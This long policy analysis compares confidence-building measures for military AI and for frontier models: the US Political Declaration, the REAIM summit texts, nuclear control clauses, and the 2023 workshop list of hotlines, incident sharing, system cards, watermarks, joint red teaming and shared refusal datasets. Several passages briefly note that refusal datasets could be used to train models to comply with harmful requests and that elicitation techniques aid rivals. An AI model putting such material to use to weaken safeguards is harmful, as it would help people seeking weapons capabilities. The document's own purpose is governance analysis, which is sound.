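- Law and oversight: armed forces adopt the principles (A), states take steps such as legal reviews to keep their systems within international law (B), and senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences (C).
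- People: staff take appropriate care (E), and those who use or approve a system have enough training to understand its limits (G).
- Design: developers minimise unintended bias (D), keep methods and data open to audit by the state's own defence personnel (F), and give each system explicit, well-defined uses (H).
- Testing and failure: states test systems rigorously throughout their life and check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features (I). They also put safeguards in place against failures, such as a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves (J).

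In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the Declaration's drafting paragraph by paragraph. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the Declaration. They say it covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and decision aids. In their account, it refers to "unintended" bias because armed forces sometimes want a bias, for example to promote more officers with language skills, and well-defined uses matter because testers need to know what they are testing for. As an example of measure J, they cite the automatic systems that destroy a malfunctioning space rocket faster than a human controller could.

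### Do the measures build confidence?

Measures A to J concern what each state does with its own forces. Suppose a Japanese drone boat strays towards a Chinese patrol ship. Japan has endorsed the Declaration, so it should have tested the boat, trained the operators and made sure they can shut it down. The Chinese captain can see none of this. He can judge the boat only by its course, and the Declaration has no rules about courses, distances or warnings.

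Measure F shows how much the text focuses on states' internal practices. It uses the word "transparent", but only in the sense of transparent to the state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks add that the measure does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to audit anything.

States that endorse the Declaration undertake to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out, continue discussing military AI among themselves, and promote the measures to the rest of the world. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and there is no set timetable or format, unlike the yearly exchange of military data under the Vienna Document. The regular discussions are for endorsing states, so a government must accept the principles before it can take part. China and Russia, whose interpretation of an incident would matter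 most to Washington and its allies, have not endorsed the Declaration.

One can reasonably argue that a shared code of conduct is itself a confidence-building measure. Horowitz and Scharre included both norms and a code of conduct in their list of such measures. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, presented the Declaration in February 2023 as part of an effort to increase "transparency, predictability, & stability", DefenseScoop reported. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said it gave states a basis for common understanding and a community in which to exchange good practice, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. If China knows that Japan's own standards call for a way to stop an autonomous boat that behaves unexpectedly, a Chinese captain who encounters one has some reason to wait and see whether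 it stops. If it does not, Beijing can cite those standards in its protest.

This works only as far as China believes Japan follows the standards. Shugart's test was whether a rival can check a promise from outside, and a rival can check almost nothing in A to J that way. The Declaration's value for building confidence therefore depends mainly on what states publish under the second undertaking. Even a description of procedure would help somewhat. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A foreign government will never read the reviews, but it knows they are required and can ask whether a particular weapon went through them.

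### Who endorsed the Declaration

By the autumn of 2023, the United States had still announced no endorsements of the Declaration by other states, according to the *American Journal of International Law* article. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the first group on 1 November, in a speech in London. Steene and Jenks put it at 32 states and Depp at 31, perhaps because one count includes the United States. Later that month, the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that the United States had joined 45 endorsing states to start carrying out the Declaration, and Vergun reported a total of 47 soon afterwards. By March 2024 the number had passed 50, according to Depp.

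More than half of the endorsers were European, but the first additions also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Norway had not signed by March 2024, and neither had nuclear-armed India, Pakistan and Israel. Depp's reservation about the list was that an agreement among states that already share a norm only writes it down.

### The nuclear point after 2023

Human control over nuclear weapons kept returning in other texts, with different wording and different supporters:

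| Date | Text | What it covers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Working paper for the non-proliferation review | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | United States, Britain and France |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Informing and executing | United States alone |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, endorsed version | No nuclear clause | More than 50 states by March 2024 |
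| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Informing and executing | About 60 states, without China |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | Authorising and carrying out a launch | United States and China |
| 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | Risks where AI and nuclear weapons meet | No nuclear-armed state in favour |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | No nuclear clause | 35 states at the summit |

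REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), known as the Blueprint for Action, restored the full "informing and executing" formula in Seoul and added that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition addresses the objection Depp had reported and may explain why states without nuclear weapons could accept the formula this time. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign.

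The Lima agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi followed two months later. It promises human judgment in authorising and carrying out a launch but not in the earlier "informing" stage, so either country could still rely on AI to decide whether a warning is real. It does have China's support. Beijing may have found the narrower promise easier to accept, but that is a guess, because the Blueprint had twenty paragraphs and China could have objected to any of them. The Lima statement also has no means of verification, and holding the two presidents' successors to it would be harder than making it.

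The United Nations did not adopt a text specifically on AI and nuclear weapons until 2025. In March of that year, SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no governance framework devoted solely to the subject. In June the UN Secretary-General urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. The General Assembly then passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Britain, France and the United States had promised human control three years earlier, so the vote does not show that they reject the principle.

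An independent commission set up by the Hague summit went further in September 2025 and recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. The A Coruña text leaves this out. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Depp gives nearly the opposite explanation for 2023, when the reported objection came from states that would not legitimise the weapons. Neither explanation is well established, since RSIS infers its reason from voting patterns and Depp's is a short report without names. But both can be right, because a government that wants abolition can object that a clause on human control legitimises nuclear weapons, while one that relies on them may see it as a first restriction.

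### A Coruña, February 2026

Of the 85 countries at the third summit, 35 signed the outcome document. The United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). It was the first time that neither had supported the summit's text. More states joined afterwards. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan. That is still fewer than in The Hague or Seoul.

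It is also the summit text with the most to offer on confidence-building. The Seoul Blueprint had encouraged such measures in a single phrase. REAIM (2026), in its *Pathways to Action*, describes what they could be:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight, legal reviews and ways of assessing risk
- joint seminars and table-top exercises
- visits to facilities or centres of excellence
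- arrangements for communication in a crisis

All of this is voluntary and comes with qualifiers such as "where feasible". But visits and crisis lines are classic confidence-building measures, which the Political Declaration lacks. The document containing these measures also warns that advances in AI may outpace the methods for checking it, and it mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which is unusual in a text about military AI.

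Some delegates told Reuters that few governments signed because tension between the United States and its European allies made them hesitate to enter joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that states unsure where they stand with Washington are reluctant to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with policies more concrete than those of earlier summits.

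The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while adversaries do not. Politics and unease about detail better explain why some states did not sign the A Coruña text. The dilemma fits a weapons ban better, and this text bans nothing. A state that signed would commit to better tests, training and records for its own forces, most of which would make its systems more reliable. The dilemma applies more to sharing information, but under the text each state may withhold whatever its security requires.

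The official account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* does not explain why China stayed out. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should play its proper role. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead. Jin also thought that both the United States and China doubted whether anyone could verify compliance. This is a journalist's commentary, not a statement of the government's position. Contacts below the official level continued at the summit, where UNIDIR met scholars from Tsinghua University to compare good practice on confidence-building measures, drawing on Tsinghua's long-running Track II dialogue with the Brookings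 Institution (UNIDIR, 2026).

### The American position

Washington's refusal in A Coruña follows from a wider change of policy under President Trump. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student report for UNIDIR). In December 2025 the United States voted against two UN resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI more broadly. It had supported the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and its main practical effect was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution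 and neither opposed nor abstained on the broader one.

None of these steps withdrew the United States from its own Political Declaration, but Horowitz and Kahn refer to the Declaration's work on helping other states build expertise as "previously done" and suggest that the summits take over some of it. They think middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should carry on without worrying too much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. That would allow states to keep exchanging good practice. It would do less to build confidence between rivals, because the measures in the *Pathways to Action* can calm a US–China crisis only if both countries use them.

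### Too little, or as much as states will accept?

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms agreements, objected on the day the first version of the Declaration came out. In its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare praised the principles but argued that any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos saw the Declaration as a response to pressure for a binding ban on autonomous weapons, which the United States had resisted. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the most backward position any state had taken in years.

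Klare is right that nobody can enforce the Declaration, but by itself this is a weak objection to a confidence-building measure, since most are voluntary and some have lasted for decades. His more serious objection is that a state can claim to comply and outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

Defenders reply that modest rules are the ones states will accept. CNAS (2023) called the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, and Steene and Jenks described the Declaration as "only a first step". The growth from no endorsements to more than 50 in about a year supports them, though gaining those endorsements partly meant giving up the nuclear clause. The A Coruña text seems to support them too, since it was more concrete and attracted fewer signatures. But relations between Washington and Europe had also worsened since Seoul, and nobody can say how many states would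 have signed the same text if relations had been better.

Talks on binding rules have not produced a treaty yet either. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every decision needs consensus. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, while others maintained that existing law was enough. The group's mandate ends in 2026, and Bruun and colleagues expect a review conference in November to decide what happens next. According to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, some people in A Coruña hoped for a smaller agreement in the meantime on a shared database of military AI incidents.

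## The list for general-purpose models, from 2023

More than two years before the A Coruña summit, the workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab had already proposed a shared database of AI incidents. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society designed possible measures in small groups. Ten of the 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The rest worked at Berkeley or at think tanks. No named author gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, although some participants stayed anonymous. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the list does not commit the companies.

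Shoker and colleagues saw a gap in the existing talks, because diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations deal with systems they recognise as weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not obviously a weapon, but it can still influence a conflict. They thought voluntary measures suited such a fast-moving technology, because governments can start small and add detail later. The participants focused on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception.

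Shoker and colleagues list seven measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, content provenance and watermarks, joint red teaming, table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. They do not claim that all seven are equally feasible, and they state the limits of most.

### Hotlines and incident sharing

A general-purpose model can leave a government unsure whether a message is genuine. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expected that fakes would be able to hold a live conversation, and that people would release series of fakes between real events to build up a false history.

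A government may also be unsure whether a person or a machine made a decision. The proceedings illustrate this with an older system because evidence about the new models was still thin. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis radar system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the identification, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and did not pass on his view. Iran could hardly have worked out from the outside how much of the error was human.

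A hotline would let one government ask another who or what caused an event. Governments could also use it beforehand to explain which acts they would not tolerate. It helps only if the other side answers, and China's military had refused an American call in February 2023, a few months before the proceedings came out. Shoker and colleagues concluded that a hotline may work only if both governments see the risks in a similar way and believe that talking reduces them. They hoped that red teaming, exercises and shared incident reports would give both governments common evidence. This reasoning is slightly circular, since rivals also need some trust to hold a joint exercise. Shoker and colleagues also warned that in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

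Incident sharing is modelled on aviation, health care and cybersecurity, where organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Two public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they consisted mostly of press reports, such as coverage of a faked image of an explosion at the Pentagon. Journalists seldom hear about dangerous behaviour that a company finds in its own tests. The participants therefore suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Its purpose would differ from that of the autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for vehicles before they meet.

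Participants in the workshop could not say what should count as an incident. A company might discover that its model can manipulate users or help design a biochemical agent before anyone is harmed, or someone might use an ordinary model to flood a country with disinformation, which does harm without revealing any new capability. A database covering both will need different rules for each. Shoker and colleagues also had not settled how contributors could report accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They pointed to methods from other industries, including anonymised data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties.

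Later authors have made some progress on the definition. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, limits the term to a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition suits an emergency line, but it would exclude a dangerous finding in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, deals with such findings separately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* defines "reporting" as notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, and leaves near misses and early warnings to voluntary "sharing". The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding can trigger a legal duty to report it.

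### System cards, watermarks and published procedures

A system card gives outsiders information about a model without giving them the model. Shoker and colleagues want cards for defence models to cover the risk that operators rely too much on the models, so that outsiders can make better sense of an accident. Their example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone used in Libya. A 2021 UN report described it as a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in combat, and experts disagreed about whether this was right. Shoker and colleagues also complain that many cards are published on websites for programmers, in language that policymakers may not understand.

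The more serious problem is that outsiders have difficulty checking a card. Many cards describe the base model, which has had only its first, general training. The public usually gets a version that the developer has trained further to make it safer, so outside testers cannot use it to reproduce what the card reports. In a military rivalry, a state may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its base model can do. Shoker and colleagues recommend backing up the cards with joint red teaming. That would help, but it would require giving the red team access to the model, and cards were appealing because they did not require access.

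Chips are easier to monitor than software, and American efforts to prevent misuse have focused on restricting their supply. Shoker and colleagues expected this not to be enough, because better algorithms and open models reduce the need for restricted hardware. Chip limits also do not control what a state does with the models it already has.

Provenance methods and watermarks address forged content. A provenance record uses cryptography to attach information about a file's origin and editing, while a watermark hides a pattern in the content. Both have weaknesses. Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and ordinary image compression destroys some image watermarks. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look artificial. Some states will not want traceable content, because they prefer operations that nobody can trace to them. The most practical suggestion in the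 proceedings is that a state could commit to using these tools in its own diplomatic and security work, even if no other state does. Its rivals could then check whether a message really came from its government.

Shoker and colleagues also propose a more modest alternative, in which a government publishes how it tests and approves its systems rather than details of the systems themselves. It might release its baseline tests or minimum performance standards. If that reveals too much, it could name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or list only the capabilities that need extra approval. The paper cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as partial progress.

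Disclosing an approval procedure is close to the openness about test processes that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, and it has the same weakness, because a rival cannot tell whether officials follow the procedure. But an approval procedure can stay the same through many releases of a general-purpose model, while a system card goes out of date with the next one. A foreign government can also learn from the procedure whose decision to ask about.

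### Joint exercises and shared tests

Red teaming a general-purpose model often means finding out what it can do, which takes little knowledge of machine learning, so a biologist or a diplomat can take part and see the risks at first hand. When the proceedings came out, several AI companies were preparing to open their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Shoker and colleagues also point to Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, in which more than two thousand experts from 32 countries took part in 2022. In both cases, the organisers largely trusted one another. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that where trust is low, even a simulation can be hard to organise.

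Shoker and colleagues suggest that rivals hold table-top exercises in unofficial talks, where each side can learn how the other would respond to a crisis. Locked Shields could add general-purpose models to its scenarios, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research could run a red-teaming exercise alongside the talks on autonomous weapons.

The last measure is to share datasets and evaluations. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Companies could pool examples of requests that models should refuse, and agree on common tests of whether they do. Small developers would benefit most, since they cannot afford large groups of outside experts. Shoker and colleagues want the pool to include material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They note that refusals protect only against dangers that someone has already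 identified. If a future model discovers a new toxic compound, no existing dataset will cover it.

### Can rivals share safety research and keep performance research private?

The case for the list rests largely on the claim that rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research private. Shoker and colleagues give the example of a model that can generate information about nuclear physics, which is a capability, but refuses to give details of bomb-building, which is a safety measure. Because capabilities can improve with little change in safety, they treat the two as separate lines of research. They add that commercial developers know this and therefore often publish their work on evaluations and provenance.

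The argument shows that better performance does not automatically make a model safer. But sharing is harmless only if making a model safer does not improve its performance, and it often does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this technique as making models both safer and more capable. The companies' record of publishing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they choose what to release and presumably hold back whatever would help a competitor.

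The claim is sound for some kinds of safety work. A model's refusal, like the permissive action link that the United States shared with the Soviet Union, restricts the use of a dangerous capability without improving it. Bucknall and colleagues use the same precedent and add that early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the nuclear weapons.

Evaluation data on chemical and biological weapons is much harder to share. If an American and a Chinese developer exchanged tests of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the questions would show which steps experts consider decisive, and the answer key might contain part of the recipe. Testers also need elicitation techniques, which are ways to get a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which considerably improved models' results on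 many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A rival could use such a technique to improve its models for any purpose. A state that wanted to build a model for weapons work could also use the test scores to check whether it was succeeding.

A developer could similarly misuse a refusal dataset by training a model to answer the listed requests. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that further training can make a model less safe, and mention an open model trained on posts from the forum 4chan.

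They propose starting with information that is public but sometimes hard to find. They consider this safer now than it will be later, when models may contribute more to biochemical discovery. Starting with public information does reduce the risk, but a well-organised collection of scattered facts could still save a weapon-maker a lot of work.

Export rules limit sharing further. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations control the transfer to foreigners of listed military technologies, including some with civilian uses, and of information about them. According to Shoker and colleagues, many developers avoid the problem by testing their models only on information that the rules do not cover. As a result, the tests that companies can most easily share abroad reveal the least about the worst dangers. Even if a model refuses every question in a test built from uncontrolled information,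 a foreign government still does not know how the model handles controlled information. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may also have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and the research itself against a separate list of controlled items.

Bucknall and colleagues also looked beyond evaluations. They assessed four areas of safety research by what a rival could gain from cooperation:

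| Area | What a rival could gain | Suitability for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verifying claims about AI systems | Details of chips or data-centre security, or a chance to hide a back door in the checking tool | Better |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Little technical knowledge, but a chance to shape standards in its own favour | Better |
| Shared infrastructure | Software or computing power that could also speed up the development of more capable models | Worse |
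| Evaluations | Elicitation techniques and sensitive information, depending on the subject | Worse |

Verification does well because it usually confirms something a party has already claimed. If a developer says how much computing power a training run used, others can check the figure without learning how to build a better model. Protocols do well because they mostly write down what everyone already knows. The table is a set of expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues say it should not discourage cooperation on evaluations. Tests for false or biased content, for example, reveal little sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early work on secure environments in which one party can run a test without exposing the test data.

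The workshop's claim therefore holds fairly well for approval procedures, provenance tools and checks on computing power, but it is weak for the tests that matter most to a government worried about new weapons. The industry seems to have reached a similar view, since it now sorts its own results by sensitivity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme that sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private.

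### Who would run the scheme, and why would rivals join?

An incident database needs money, trained staff and an operator that contributors trust. Participants suggested new offices in existing agencies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and its foreign counterparts. They also suggested an international institution that would oversee compliance and reward members. Countries that accepted monitoring would first get access to testing facilities, and later to data and subsidies for their startups. According to the proceedings, however, shared data may not tempt the United States and China, which already have plenty. Some countries may also expect the measures to put them at a disadvantage, and a promise of data may not change their minds.

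Two of the workshop's groups independently compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an analogy that the proceedings call "potentially problematic". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for AI". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Such access is a stronger incentive than a pool of data, but the forum would be much closer to regulation than to a voluntary measure, and China would have reason to distrust a body led by Washington.

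The participants also worried that diplomats know too little about the technology. An official who doesn't know that a company at home has developed a capability cannot reassure a foreign counterpart about it. A month after the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues wrote in a summary that each measure still needed a timetable, a division of work between companies and governments, and named staff with the authority to run it.

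### Contact points between developers

The hotlines on the 2023 list would connect governments. For companies, the proceedings suggested an informal meeting where people who already know one another professionally could discuss incidents. The nearest thing to a standing contact point between developers came in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, setting up secure ways to share safety information had been part of the Forum's mandate since its launch in July 2023.

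Under the agreement, members can share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs of an attempt to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. If one company finds that a new model can plan a cyberattack, it can warn the other five before they release something similar.

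The Frontier Model Forum's agreement handles the overlap between safety and performance better than the workshop did. It limits what recipients may do with safety information, rather than assuming the information is commercially harmless. A member may use a competitor's finding to improve its safeguards, evaluations or safety research, but not for other purposes. It took legal and technical work to let companies talk candidly while protecting their intellectual property and staying within antitrust law.

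This use restriction is easier to keep among six companies with American owners than between American and Chinese ones. Neither an American nor a Chinese developer would have much chance of discovering that a competitor in the other country had used its finding to improve a product. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved. It describes the exchange as ongoing and leaves emergency response mainly to the affected company. The Forum's account does not mention military use.

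### Evaluation exchanges, thresholds and notice of training runs

In April 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, agreed to hold joint red-team exercises and share evaluation datasets. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls this the first formal partnership of its kind and reports that Singapore and Canada later made agreements too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. This cooperation carries out two of the workshop's proposals, but among allies that have little fear of attacking one another by mistake. An exchange with a rival needs a counterpart institution, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's answer to these institutes.

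An exchange of results also needs a common scale. Many developers now set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to take extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the practice to September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies that set such thresholds. Four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus among its members on one central threshold for biological risks.

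Agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities could fill a gap in the 2023 list. If every company defines danger differently, a foreign government cannot interpret a warning that a model has reached "level three". With a shared definition, it could compare the warning with its own tests and know which safeguards to expect. This would still depend on the developer detecting the capability.

Several authors have proposed advance notice of training runs, in which a developer creates a new model. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes the idea from a US–Soviet agreement of 1971 that covered nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches. Under his version, Washington and Beijing would tell each other about major training runs. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a developer could disclose, including:

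- when training will begin and end, and how much computing power it will use
- what the training data contain, for example biological sequences
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it

The list resembles a notice of a missile test, which gives a date and impact area, but a recipient would find it much harder to check. Radar can track a missile, but satellite images might confirm only that a data centre exists, not what is being trained there. The developer may also, in good faith, forecast the model's abilities incorrectly. A government that fears sabotage will not want to tell a hostile rival where its most important data centre is.

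### Cyber risks and the proposals for Washington and Beijing

The 2023 workshop excluded cyber risks because, as Shoker and colleagues explained in a footnote, lawyers, NATO and a UN expert group had already done so much work on cyber conflict that the subject deserved its own forum. That was sensible at the time, but it now leaves the largest gap in the list. According to Karson and Koh, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model that alarmed officials in both countries, appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI. Karson and Koh want a channel for emergencies, including one in which a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

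Proposals from both countries now give cyber risks high priority. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents, and treats misuse by non-state actors as the most promising area for early cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects narrow measures on cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and technical channels for expert bodies to compare evaluations. It expects this to take at least one to two years.

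American authors disagree about how much the two governments can share at the start. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests they could exchange the best ways to red team models for biological and chemical weapons risks. Bucknall and colleagues give good reason for caution, since these methods can include elicitation techniques and sensitive knowledge. Brookings more modestly recommends that technical experts meet often to discuss how to assess and reduce models' risks, without bargaining. Limits on releases might come later, after the two sides have built some trust. This approach is slower, but the early meetings could begin with protocols and leave the weapons data for later.

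Other proposals would use confidence-building measures to prepare for much more capable AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build international tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors. The think tank IFP, which reports this figure, recommends that the US and China write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification.

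*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials as a step towards a binding agreement. The proposal responds to the fear that one country may mistake the other's rapid progress for preparation for an attack. It extends the reasoning behind missile notices to the frontier list, where the sign that could be misread is a leap in capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests shared safety research and joint demonstrations of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It leaves open which historical measures would carry over to advanced AI.

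A few of the later proposals cover military use. Ruhl wants his hotline to cover both kinds of AI, so that Washington could use it to explain a runaway drone in the South China Sea, or Beijing to warn about a civilian model in a third country. His agreement would require notice of both training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Ruhl also manages the fund that paid for the later CNAS work on the autonomous incidents agreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists a bilateral dialogue on military uses of AI as one option. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends confidence-building measures to make military AI research more open among the leading AI countries. It notes that defence contractors have already partnered with AI companies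 to build military applications on frontier models.

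## The two lists compared, measure by measure

Most measures on one list have a counterpart on the other that serves the same purpose. The military measures in the table come mainly from the 2021 CNAS list, and the frontier measures come mainly from the 2023 workshop. Later proposals, such as notice of training runs and the exercises in the A Coruña text, fill some gaps.

| Function and list | Measure | Who tells whom | What they disclose | How others could check |
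|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, military | Notice of deployments; naval hotline | One military tells another | Where autonomous vehicles will operate; what is happening in an encounter | Compare the message with radar tracks |
| Warning, frontier | Crisis hotline; notice of training runs | One government tells another, using facts from developers | Who or what caused an event; when a large training run will start | Own intelligence; satellite images of data centres, which show little |
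| Incidents, military | Consultation under an autonomous incidents agreement | The two militaries involved tell each other | How the vehicles behaved | Each side's own sensor records |
| Incidents, frontier | Shared incident database | Developers and governments tell other contributors | Faults, misuse and near misses | Reproduce the fault on the same model |
| Testing, military | Published test procedures; common standards | A defence ministry tells other states | How it tests, without the results | No good check from outside |
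| Testing, frontier | Red teaming; shared evaluations | A developer tells partners or the public | Abilities and failures that testers found | Repeat the tests on the same version |
| Description, military | Military-to-military dialogue | Officers tell their counterparts in private | How a system will behave | Watch the system in use |
| Description, frontier | System card | A developer tells the public | Intended uses, limits and test results | Joint red teaming |
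| Machine involvement, military | Marking of vehicles | The owner tells anyone nearby | How autonomous the vehicle is | See whether the mark is there, but not whether it is true |
| Machine involvement, frontier | Watermarks; provenance records | A developer or government tells readers | The origin of content, and any edits | Detection software, unless someone has removed or forged the mark |
| Practice, military | Track II talks; table-top exercises | Experts and officials tell one another | How each side might respond in a crisis | Compare with later conduct |
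| Practice, frontier | Joint red teaming; table-top exercises | Companies, officials and experts tell one another | What a model can do; how each side might respond | Participants see the model's answers themselves |
| Limits, military | Off-limits areas; launch rules | Governments tell one another | Where vehicles will not go; which decisions humans keep | Radar for the areas; nothing for launch decisions |
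| Limits, frontier | Refusals; shared refusal datasets | Developers tell one another | Which requests a model should refuse | Put the requests to the model |

In nearly every military row, a government or its armed forces act, and they usually address a foreign counterpart. In most frontier rows, a developer acts and addresses the public or other developers. Officials in a rival's foreign ministry can read a system card, but the company did not write it for them and has little reason to answer their questions.

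The ways of checking differ too. In the 2024 UNIDIR report, Puscas borrows a distinction from a UN expert group on outer space, which in 2013 separated measures on capabilities from measures on behaviour. Most military measures concern behaviour, which a neighbouring state can often observe from outside, while most frontier measures concern what a model can do, which nobody can find out without using it. Both lists have exceptions. No outsider can confirm that a ministry follows its published test procedure. A model's refusal to answer a forbidden question is behaviour, and anyone with an account can test for it on a public model, though not on a copy that a military runs on its own network.

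### The same words for different things

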